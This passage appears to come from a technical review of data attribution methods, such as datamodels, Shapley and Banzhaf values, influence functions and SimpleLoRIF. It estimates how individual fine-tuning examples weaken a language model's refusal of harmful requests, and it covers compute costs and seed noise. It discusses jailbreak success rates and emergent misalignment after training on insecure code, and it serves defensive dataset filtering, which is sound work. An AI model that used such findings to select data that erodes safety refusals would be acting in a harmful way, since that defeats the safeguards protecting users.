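| Constant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
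| 115 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| 75 | −10 | −10 | +20 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | +30 |

Adding the same amount to every coefficient raises every prediction equally, and lowering the constant can cancel the increase. The data therefore show that C's effect on refusal is 30 points higher than A's or B's, but not whether A and B lower refusal. A small sparsity penalty would favor the last row because its coefficients have the smallest total size. That row gives A and B no effect, although either one alone lowers refusal by 30 points.

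For the same reason, if 100 equally damaging examples lowered refusal by 70 points in total, a datamodel fitted to subsets of 50 could give all of them a value of zero. This matters little for ranking examples, but it means that a positive value may not mean an example adds refusals.

The remedy is to vary the subset sizes deliberately and include the original model, v(∅), among the observations. Including each example by an independent coin toss varies the size only slightly, because with 5,000 examples nearly all the subsets would contain between 2,400 and 2,600 of them.

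### The linear datamodeling score

The regression also suggests a way to test values obtained by other methods. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is computed by drawing random subsets of a fixed size, retraining a model on each, and adding up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the behavior of the retrained models. It is 1 if the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. With several target outputs, such as several harmful prompts, one computes the LDS for each and averages the results.

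The test works for Shapley values, influence functions or similarity scores, because each assigns every example a number and those numbers can be added. In their comparisons, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the five outputs for each half. They describe fitted datamodels as a kind of "oracle" for this test, accurate but often requiring too much compute. They offer TRAK as a gradient-based substitute that needs less.

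On all eight subsets of the worked example, the Shapley and Banzhaf values would both have an LDS of 0.93, and the leave-one-out effects would have 0.85. On the three pairs alone, all of them would score 1. Scores of +100 for A, +100 for B and +130 for C would also get an LDS of 1 on the pairs, even though they mark two damaging examples as strongly protective. When all the subsets are the same size, adding the same error to every example's score doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the LDS can't detect a wrong sign caused by that error. The LDS also doesn't measure scale, since multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the order unchanged.

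A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top of the ranking is correct either. *LoRIF* (2026) notes that the score combines the values of all the training examples, but a developer looking for the worst ten needs those ten to be right. *LoRIF* compares the LDS with a test that checks only the highest-scoring examples and needs no retraining. The two measures agreed closely across attribution methods, except for one based on representation similarity.

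A low LDS can also result from random variation between training runs, which limits how high any method can score. Vary and colleagues show that with R runs per subset, noise divides the ordinary correlation by √(1 + ν/R), where ν is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. They estimate ν at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one run per subset, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 for the classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. Nobody seems to have measured ν for refusal, so a low score there could come from inaccurate estimates of the examples' effects or from noisy fine-tuning.

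### Datamodels of fine-tuned language models

No published study seems to have fitted a datamodel to predict refusal or harmfulness. The closest is another experiment by Heidari and colleagues, who fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on made-up associations between sports and music. They divided the optional training documents into ten groups of four and included another 80 documents in every run. The 96 runs covered 88 combinations of groups, plus eight repeats with different random seeds. The outcome was a log probability measured on 80 test prompts.

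A linear datamodel predicted 58% of the variance in outcomes for combinations it had not seen, and a model that allowed the groups to interact predicted 67%. Both results are much weaker than the image results, but the fit used fewer than a hundred runs, and most outcomes came from single runs, without averaging to reduce noise. The experiment was also designed so that sport and music documents would matter in combination, which is hard for a linear model to capture.

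Other studies have used the LDS to test attribution scores on fine-tuned language models, and their results vary greatly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports 0.11 for its method on Pythia-14M, a very small model, after a wide search for good settings. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports 0.97 on Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

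The higher figure comes from a more favorable test. Ilyas and Engstrom removed only a random 1% of the data at a time and kept the random seed and the order of the examples fixed, which eliminates the noise between runs. Within that test, the result is strong evidence that adding up individual effects can predict how small changes to a fine-tuning set affect the model's loss on test examples. Loss is a smooth measure of how improbable a text is under the model. A refusal margin is similarly smooth, so the same approach could plausibly work for it.

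The grouped design is the easiest to apply to refusal. A developer could divide a fine-tuning set into ten groups by topic or source, train a model on each of about a hundred combinations of groups, varying in size, and estimate each group's effect on refusal. Doing the same for 5,000 separate examples would mean estimating 5,000 coefficients, which a hundred runs can't determine unless nearly all of them are zero.

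## How many fine-tuning runs would this take, and what do the shortcuts give up?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and each fine-tuning run takes ten minutes on one GPU. Leave-one-out needs 10,001 runs, one on the full dataset and one without each example. A Shapley estimate from 1,000 random orders needs a run after every addition in every order, or about 10 million runs. A datamodel needs one run per subset, and 20,000 subsets would be a modest number.

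| Method | Fine-tuning runs | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10,001 | 1,670 | 9 days |
| Datamodel, 20,000 subsets | 20,000 | 3,300 | 17 days |
| Shapley values, 1,000 orders | 10,000,000 | 1.7 million | 24 years |

These counts leave out evaluation. If every model answers 330 harmful prompts, the Shapley estimate also needs 3.3 billion replies, each of which must be graded. The counts also do not adjust for run length. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the Shapley figure falls by about half, and so does the datamodel figure if each subset holds half the data.

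Other corrections raise the estimates. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 runs, or six per coefficient. At that ratio, 10,000 examples would take 60,000 runs, or 10,000 GPU-hours. Leave-one-out needs even more runs, because one example's effect is usually smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. *LoRIF* measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages individually from a training set of 1,024, and repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 runs. Using 50 seeds for each of 10,000 examples would take about 500,000 runs and 83,000 GPU-hours.

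A large company could afford the fine-tuning runs in the cheaper rows of the table for an important dataset. Nobody would pay for the runs in the Shapley row, so every practical method replaces the individual examples, the large model, or the retraining with something else.

### Valuing groups instead of examples

Grouping examples reduces the number of runs because each group counts as one player in the Shapley calculation. If the developer sorts the 10,000 examples into ten groups, there are only 1,023 nonempty combinations to fine-tune on, and computing exact Shapley values for the groups takes about 170 GPU-hours. But a group's value doesn't show which of its thousand examples matter, and harmful and protective examples in the same group can cancel out.

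Tamine and colleagues reduce the cost further for whole datasets of human preferences. Training one model per dataset and adding up the effects takes nine runs for nine datasets, instead of 511. For a combination S of datasets, the reconstructed score of a reply y to a prompt x is

score(y | x, S) = log p₀(y | x) + Σᵢ [ log pᵢ(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) ], summing over the datasets i in S

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model and pᵢ the probability under the model trained on dataset i alone. To check the reconstruction, they trained four base models on combinations of three, six and nine datasets, one dataset after another. They then compared how strongly the real and reconstructed models favored the better of two replies. The errors never exceeded twice the typical difference between two runs with different seeds. This is encouraging, but they trained on the datasets in sequence,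 whereas most developers fine-tune on a shuffled mixture.

A more serious problem for measuring refusal is that the reconstruction can score existing replies but can't write new ones for a judge to read. A developer could instead use the difference in score between a prepared refusal and a prepared harmful answer as the utility. But that difference is a sum of separate contributions, one per dataset, so each dataset's Shapley value is just its effect when used alone. In the worked example, the separate effects of A, B and C add up to −55, but refusal falls by only 10 when they are used together. The assumption that saves fine-tuning runs therefore rules out the redundancy that Shapley values are supposed to handle. Counting the prompts on which the refusal scores higher would bring back some interaction between datasets, but only because a prompt's score difference has to cross a threshold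 to change the count.

### Borrowing values from a smaller model

Another option is to keep the individual examples but make each run faster. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (Schoch, Mishra and Ji, 2023) replaces the language model with a simple linear classifier. Its method, TS-DShapley, passes each example through the language model once and compresses the activations from the second-to-last layer to 32 numbers. Training the classifier on those numbers is fast enough to repeat many times on small random subsets. The method then discards the examples with the lowest Shapley values, up to the point where the classifier's accuracy peaks, and fine-tunes the language model on the rest.

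This filtering raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.8% to 80.1% on a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the same number of random examples lowered it to 68.4%. On two larger datasets, the gains from filtering were 0.3 and 0.2 points. When the values for RoBERTa came from the activations of a different small model, accuracy on the first dataset was 76.2%, lower than with no filtering.

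It is hard to see how this shortcut would work for refusal. Examples like those in Alpaca weaken refusal by changing the language model's weights, which stay fixed here while the classifier trains. The classifier could learn to tell requests that deserve a refusal from requests that deserve an answer, but Alpaca consists almost entirely of answers and would give it only one class to learn.

A smaller language model is a more natural stand-in. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. The 57-million-parameter models used 175 times less compute than the largest ones, but the training sets that gave the small models a low loss generally gave the large models a low loss too, even on tests where the small models answered no better than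 chance. The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, especially for the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest.

A 175-fold saving would reduce the leave-one-out figure from 1,670 GPU-hours to about 10, and the Shapley figure to about 9,500. However, the study compared whole training sets, such as Wikipedia against other sources, and swapping one set for another changes a model far more than removing one example does. Khaddaj and colleagues did test the values of individual examples, on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, values from networks up to 1,000 times smaller had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of at least 0.19. This was close to the 0.21 for values from the large network, but that score was itself low.

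A stand-in model for measuring refusal also has to refuse harmful requests, so it would have to be a small chat model with its own safety training. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Follow the Gradient*, in which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored examples with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the highest-scoring fifth made larger models from three families harder to jailbreak. This suggests that a rough ranking of examples transfers to larger models, but it doesn't show that individual values do.

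### Shapley values from a single run

In-Run Data Shapley, from Wang and colleagues, requires no retraining. Training consists of many small steps, each using a batch of examples. For every example in the batch, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight giving how fast the loss on that example would rise if that weight increased. The program then moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the sum of the gradients.

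The players are now the examples in one batch, and the winnings are the fall in loss on a target reply during that step. If the step is small, this fall is approximately a sum with one term per example. With the sign chosen so that positive means a lower loss on the target, the term for example i at step t is

ηₜ × g_target · gᵢ

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the target is a refusal with gradient (3, 1), and a training example has gradient (−2, 1). The dot product is −6 + 1 = −5, so the step on this example makes the refusal less likely.

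Because the terms add up, an example's marginal effect is the same whichever other examples have already joined. The Shapley value averages that effect over all orders, so for each step it equals the example's term. By the additivity axiom, an example's values for all the steps add up to its value for the whole run. An earlier method, TracIn, also adds up gradient dot products, using copies of the model saved during training. Wang and colleagues show that TracIn's ideal version, with a saved copy at every step, is identical to their simplest formula.

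The calculation takes about as long as ordinary training if the GPU has enough memory. For the 10,000 examples, that is ten minutes instead of 1.7 million hours. On GPT-2, the simple formula predicted the change in loss at a single step with an error generally below 10%. A more exact version, which includes interactions between examples in the same batch, had an error below 4%. However, it needs a second backward pass, the part of computing gradients that takes the most compute.

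Even if the error at each step is small, the total can predict the result of retraining poorly. The formula always uses the weights from the real run, which trained on all the data. If an example had been missing at step 5, the weights at step 6 and every later step would have been slightly different, and the formula ignores this. Order also affects the scores of the near-duplicates A and B. If A comes first, the model has already learned most of B's content by the time it reaches B, so B's gradient is smaller and the formula attributes more of the change in refusal to A. If B came first, the formula would attribute more to B. The scores may be a fair account of one run, but they are little help in predicting what either example would do in the next one.

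*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the target replies have to be ready before training starts. A developer who discovers a new kind of harmful request afterward has to train again, which is only a nuisance when a run takes ten minutes but becomes an obstacle when runs are long.

### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Influence functions start from the finished model and try to estimate the leave-one-out effect directly. Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. If we now give example i a little extra weight ε, the minimum shifts by approximately

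−ε H⁻¹ gᵢ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Removing the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The predicted leave-one-out effect on the log probability of a target refusal is therefore

(1/n) × g_targetᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

A positive result means the refusal is more likely with the example than without it. Dropping H⁻¹ leaves the gradient dot product from the previous method.

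The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, and its training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second, so that the Hessian H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The target's gradient is (1, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Q | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Q has 20 times as much influence as P, although its dot product is only a fifth as large. P pushes strongly on the first weight, but the rest of the data constrain that weight tightly, so it hardly moves. Q pushes on a weight that nothing else constrains.

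For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Practical methods usually approximate H from the training gradients alone and add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal so that the inverse exists. Even this approximation needs further simplification.

One simplification is K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries. The two tables have about 10 million entries in total. EK-FAC makes another pass over the training data to correct the estimated amount of curvature in each direction. These methods keep the gradients at full size, which is usually too large to store, so each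 new batch of targets requires computing all the training gradients again.

The alternative is to shorten the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix turns billions of numbers into a much shorter list. This random projection leaves dot products unchanged on average, and the individual errors shrink as the lists get longer. TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the trained model's output as a linear function of its weights, projects the gradients, and computes influence in the smaller space, where the Hessian is small enough to invert. LoGRA saves memory by projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients separately. LoRIF compresses the result again.

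That paper compared several methods on GPT-2 small, with 233,000 training passages from Wikipedia and 487 target passages:

| Method | LDS | Preparation | Time to score all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.058 | not given | 3.5 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 37 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 6 hours | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 7 hours | 20 hours |

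The dot product and LoGRA used projections of the same size, so nearly all of the gap between their scores (0.058 and 0.312) comes from the curvature correction. LoGRA's score also depended on the length of its projected gradients, falling to 0.137 when they took up 36 gibibytes (GiB) of storage instead of 575.

### One example through SimpleLoRIF

Reddy and colleagues wanted to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and they gave up some accuracy to do so. Their method is called SimpleLoRIF. One of the examples is a word problem about Emily, who is ten and has planted a cherry tree that takes nine years to bloom. The answer works out that five years remain, so she will be 15. SimpleLoRIF processes it as follows:

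1. The program runs the text through the whole 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and computes the loss.
2. It works backward from the loss through the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network, and stops there. At every linear layer in those blocks, this yields two lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word): the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs.
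3. Fixed random matrices shorten each list to 32 numbers. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a 32-by-32 grid. The sum of the grids for all the tokens is a compressed gradient for the layer, with 1,024 numbers.
4. The program looks for two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, whose products come as close as possible to the whole grid. It stores these 64 numbers and discards the grid.

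The target set goes through the same steps. It consists of 43,469 unsafe replies, with their prompts, from a collection called SafeRLHF. The similarity between training example i and target t is then

Σ (uᵢ · uₜ) × (vᵢ · vₜ), summing over the layers

The v product measures whether the two texts produce similar inputs to the layer, and the u product measures whether training on them would push the layer's outputs in the same direction. If the inputs are similar but the pushes go in opposite directions, the layer contributes a negative number. The method sorts the targets into clusters and scores each example by its average similarity to the nearest cluster. A high score predicts a negative safety value. The example about Emily's cherry tree ranked in the top 20%, though nothing in its text looks dangerous.

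The method is very fast because scoring uses gradients from only a small part of the network. Computing the stored numbers for all 939,343 examples took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take about five GPU-minutes, half the time of a single fine-tuning run in the count above. Scoring with a larger model takes longer. LoRIF took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU to process 2.2 million examples with OLMo-3-7B, or roughly 19 minutes per 10,000, about the time of two fine-tuning runs.

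Storing one pair of lists instead of the whole grid saves a great deal of space, but in a comparable test on GPT-2, *LoRIF* found that it lowered the LDS from 0.35 to 0.21. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks after testing how well gradient similarity predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. Two blocks gave an AUROC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The team didn't repeat this comparison for refusal, which may depend on different layers.

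They drop the curvature correction because they only want to rank examples for removal, not predict the size of each removal's effect. That doesn't fully justify dropping it, because the correction also changes the ranking, as it did for P and Q. Without the correction, the LDS, which is itself a rank correlation, fell from 0.312 to 0.058.

Plain dot products do better on a different test. For each target, *LoRIF* took the eight highest-scoring examples, trained OLMo-3-7B on them for one step, and measured how much the target's probability rose. The rise was 0.55% with LoGRA's curvature correction and 0.41% with plain dot products, so the simpler score may be good enough for finding the worst examples. But a one-step test favors dot products because they predict the effect of one small step.

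### A small change near one model

All these gradient scores are derivatives. They measure how fast the loss on a target changes when one example gets slightly more or less weight, at one setting of the model's parameters. Retraining without the example starts again from the original model and follows a different path, which may end at different parameters.

The influence function formula closes this gap only if training has reached a true minimum of the loss and the loss curves upward in every direction there. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions, and that the standard fixes, such as damping, move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. One or two passes of fine-tuning leave a chat model a long way from a minimum.

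*LoRIF* used 2,550 runs to compare the predicted and measured effects of removing each of 50 passages, averaging both over 50 seeds to remove most of the noise. For each target, the paper ranked the passages by predicted effect and by measured effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for the LoRIF method and 0.36 for LoGRA. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that the method puts about 64% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for guessing. The scores contain information about leave-one-out effects, but they aren't reliable enough for a developer to tell which of two examples is worse.

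What the score measures also depends on which model supplies the gradients. Gradients from the original aligned model describe the first small step away from it, so they approximate the effect of an example on its own. Gradients from the fine-tuned model describe a small change after all the other examples have had their effect, which is closer to leave-one-out. In the worked example, A has an effect of −30 on its own and −5 by leave-one-out, while C has +5 and +25. Scores from the original model would therefore make A look most important, and scores from the fine-tuned model would favor C. SimpleLoRIF takes its gradients from a model that has not yet trained on Tulu 3, which suits a filter that runs before training. It would tend to underrate refusal demonstrations, for the same reason that C has a small effect on its own.

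*Follow the Gradient* shows how much scores can depend on whether the gradients come from the model before or after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code sometimes makes a model give harmful replies about unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues collected such replies, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the replies. With gradients from a Mistral model already trained on the insecure code, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time. With gradients from the same model before that training, the figure for the same examples was 43.1%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. For a Qwen model, the figures were 60.4% after training and 55.2% before.

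### What do the influential examples contain?

A high score could still come from something incidental, such as a shared topic or a similar length. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-style models they trained from scratch. They picked a property that a model can learn from identifiable sentences, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they could be fairly confident that the removed sentences had taught the first model something. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

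On the model with the most training data, the share reached 86% for sentences like "there are few cars" and about 50% for two other grammatical patterns. It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A keyword search got a perfect score on reflexives, better than any influence method, but did worse on most of the other patterns. Of the three influence methods, plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest and K-FAC was the most reliable.

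Many of the other sentences were related to the property more loosely. For "the boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might resemble "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in question, and 19% mentioned both. The scores may still be right, because a sentence about a knee may well help a model learn reflexives, and the experiment removed the whole set of sentences with the property, never just the top ten. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a parallel study by Dai and colleagues that did remove indirectly related influential sentences, and accuracy fell more than after removing random ones. The models were small, each trained with a single seed, and the study covers pretraining, so it can only suggest what would happen with refusal.

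Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. For reflexives and words like "anymore", using the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. The equivalent for refusal would be to score each training example against both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, then take the difference. Otherwise, an example about chemistry could score highly against a harmful answer about chemistry just because they share a subject.

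About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large share of the score. Fine-tuning datasets also contain many very short replies, including refusals, so a developer who scales gradients this way should check whether the top of the ranking is mostly short examples.

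## Do the values survive a change of random seed?

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, it sets the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, which may refuse at different rates. If an example's safety value is −2 points with one seed and +1 with another, those values give a developer no reason to keep or drop the example.

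Refusal varies between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination, and gave every model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over Dolly, depending on the seed. Results also differed when they tested the same fine-tuned model five times, because sampling made each reply partly random.

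### Four sources of instability

Four things can change an estimated value:

| What changes | Example | How to reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | A new data order, or new starting values for LoRA | Average over more runs on the same data |
| Sampled subsets or orders | A second set of 1,000 random orders | Sample more of them |
| Rest of the dataset | The same refusal demonstration among different Alpaca answers | Average over several datasets |
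| Evaluation prompts | A different set of 520 harmful requests | Use more prompts |

Changing the rest of the dataset can change an example's true value as well as the estimate. In the worked example, A lowers refusal by 30 points on its own but by only 5 when B is present. One response is to average an example's Shapley value over many datasets drawn from the same source, which gives the distributional Shapley value. Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2020) derived formulas for it in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, but only for simple statistical models such as linear regression.

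The error from sampling orders is the easiest to bound. According to *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), an estimate is within ε of one example's Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orders m satisfies

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the range of the example's marginal effects. For A they run from −30 to −5, so r is 25, and getting within 1 point with 95% probability takes 1,153 orders. This bound is cautious, since A's marginal effects have a standard deviation of 11.3 points and a normal approximation gives about 490 orders. Both figures assume that every v(S) is known exactly, with no training noise.

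### How many runs does one example need?

Suppose that attack success rate (ASR) varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, a spread that He and colleagues found when fine-tuning on ordinary examples. A developer trains r models with the example and r without it, then subtracts one average from the other. The standard error, the typical size of the error in that difference, is

8.6 × √(2/r)

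In the full fine-tuning run by Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples changed ASR by an average of about 0.7 points each. The table shows how well the developer could measure an effect of that size:

| Runs with the example, and as many without | Standard error | Chance of getting the sign right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 points | 52% |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 55% |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 72% |
| 2,370 | 0.25 points | 99.7% |

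With one run of each kind, the developer can do little better than chance at judging whether an example raises or lowers refusal. A standard error of 0.25 points gives about an 80% chance that an effect of 0.7 points will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reaching that standard error for all 100 examples would take about 239,000 runs, even if they share the runs on the full dataset. If there are only a few of these shared runs, an error in their average shifts all the leave-one-out effects by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged but may make many of the signs wrong.

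The noise may be smaller than this. Fraser and colleagues report a range of 9 points over five seeds in their most extreme case, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The developer would then need about 510 runs with the example and 510 without.

Larger datasets make the problem much worse. If 10,000 examples shared the same total loss, the average effect would be 0.007 points, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so each comparison would take 10,000 times as many. Shapley values shrink a little more slowly. Tamine and colleagues show that, for smooth utilities, one example's Shapley value falls roughly as log(n)/n in a dataset of n examples. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 would divide it by about 53, so the developer would still need about 2,800 times as many repetitions. Even a small absolute error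 can therefore be larger than every value in the dataset.

Fixing the seed and the data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom did, removes most of this noise from a comparison, but the result is then the example's effect under that seed only.

### More runs can't replace more prompts

On a test of 520 prompts with an ASR of 13%, the sampling error is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 520), or about 1.5 points per run. This is the error in using those prompts to estimate the ASR on all similar prompts. In a single run, it is negligible compared with the 8.6 points of training noise. But developers normally reuse the same prompts for every run, so averaging over runs doesn't remove the sampling error.

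Reusing the same prompts cancels part of the error when the developer subtracts one ASR from another. Suppose that after an example is dropped, the model refuses 2% of all harmful prompts that it previously answered, and answers 1% that it previously refused. The net effect is 1 point. With 520 prompts, the standard error of that effect is 0.76 points, even with unlimited training runs. Reducing it to 0.25 points would take about 4,800 prompts.

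Habibi and colleagues saw a related problem when they attributed refusal to 200 training examples. They redrew their 2,000 harmful evaluation prompts with different random seeds and computed Cohen's d, the difference between groups in standard deviations, from the influence scores. Cohen's d ranged from −1.04 to 0.20, so even its sign depended on which prompts they drew.

Target sets for gradient methods have the same weakness. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) ranked the fine-tuning examples of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by their influence on correct answers. Rankings based on 10 target answers correlated at only about 0.5 with rankings based on 100. With 50 targets, the correlation was 0.70 for mathematics and 0.60 for code. The paper describes these estimates as stable, but a developer who used 10 harmful replies as targets could remove quite different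 examples than a developer who used 100.

### Why averaging over subsets helps

Datamodels and Banzhaf values need fewer runs because every run counts toward every example's estimate. If each run trains on a random half of the data, about 4,740 runs give each of the 100 examples about 2,370 runs with it and 2,370 without. Leave-one-out needed 239,000 runs for the same standard error. The 4,740 figure accounts only for training noise. Differences between the subsets add variation, although a regression can remove the part that the other examples' coefficients explain.

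Shapley values are also easier to distinguish from training noise, because the average includes small datasets, where an example's effect is larger. A has a Shapley value of −14.2 but a leave-one-out effect of only −5, so averaging out the training noise to the same relative precision would take about an eighth as many repetitions for the Shapley value, though variation between orders reduces this advantage. An order-based estimate still subtracts the results of two noisy runs each time an example joins, so 2,370 orders of 100 examples would take about 237,000 runs.

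Wang and Jia tested how much training noise changes the rankings by estimating the values of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, five of them mislabeled, in five runs with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. For leave-one-out and Shapley values, fewer than 10% of the images stayed in the top or bottom part of the ranking in all five runs, wherever they set the cutoff.

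They explain the Banzhaf value's advantage with a quantity called the safety margin. Take two examples i and j, and suppose that adding i gives a higher utility than adding j, by at least τ on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the utilities that could reverse the order of such a pair. They measure the disturbance as the length of a vector with one entry for every subset. For n examples, the margins are:

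| Method | Safety margin | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σₖ 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)), for k from 1 to n − 1 | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 512τ |

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so an error of typical size e in every utility gives a total disturbance of about 1,000e (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). As the number of examples increases, the Banzhaf margin grows at the same rate as this total. The other two margins don't grow as fast because their methods depend heavily on a few subsets. Leave-one-out uses only the full dataset and the datasets with one example missing. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, and there are only 20 subsets of size 1 and 20 of size 19, so an error in one of them has a large effect.

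The theorem covers the worst possible noise, but real training noise isn't concentrated on the most sensitive subsets. The experiment is more persuasive, though part of the gap may come from the estimation method, since the Banzhaf estimate can reuse every run for every example. The five runs used the same sampled subsets and differed only in training noise, so their estimates share the same sampling error and can agree closely while still being inaccurate.

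A stable ranking isn't necessarily the most useful. When Wang and Jia searched for wrong labels in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values did best on six. On a fraud dataset, Banzhaf values had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.47, against 0.65 for Shapley values. Banzhaf values can also give almost no blame to a large group of near-copies, which is a drawback when studying refusal.

### Changing the dataset instead of the seed

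Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, studied a different kind of stability, namely whether an example's value keeps its sign when the rest of the dataset changes. Their method is FreeShap, which replaces fine-tuning with a calculation based on gradients from the original model. For each example, it computes how the model's outputs would respond to a small change in every weight. The dot products of these gradients form a table of similarities K, the empirical neural tangent kernel. The predicted output for a test input x after training on S is

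f(x) = K(x, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ Y

where Y holds the labels of the examples in S. Evaluating another subset only requires other rows and columns of the same table, so the program can go through thousands of subsets without fine-tuning. On four text classification tasks with 500 training examples each, FreeShap's values had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with Shapley values from actual fine-tuning of BERT.

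Their definition of robustness starts with a consistently harmful example, meaning one whose expected marginal effect is negative at every subset size. They redraw all the other examples from the same source. The method is β-robust for this example if the probability that its score has the wrong sign is β, so a lower β is better. The definition treats consistently helpful examples the same way, but it doesn't cover an example that helps in small datasets and hurts in large ones.

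To test this, they placed each of 50 examples in five different datasets and counted how many examples changed sign at least once. The ranges cover the four tasks:

| Dataset size | Leave-one-out | Shapley (FreeShap) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86–98% | 18–56% |
| 1,000 | 38–100% | 28–54% |
| 2,000 | 78–100% | 44–66% |

If the signs were independent coin tosses, about 94% of examples would change sign at least once in five datasets. Most of the leave-one-out results are close to that. Shapley values were more stable in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but about half still changed sign with 2,000 examples, a higher share than with 500 on all four tasks. This suggests they may be even less stable for fine-tuning sets of 5,000 or 10,000.

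These results don't show whether values survive a new seed. FreeShap uses kernel regression, which has no data order or random starting weights, so its Shapley values contain no training noise. A developer who fine-tunes on one fixed dataset faces the opposite situation, in which the data stay the same and the seed changes. The comparison may also favor Shapley values, because Wang and colleagues approximated them with the kernel but computed leave-one-out scores exactly. If the exact computation involved real fine-tuning, training noise would have flipped the signs of some leave-one-out scores.

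### Treating a value as a distribution

Another approach is to study the distribution of an example's effects across training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, did this with small image classifiers. They trained ten models with each example and ten without it, then tested whether the difference could be distinguished from noise, with a low p-value indicating that it could.

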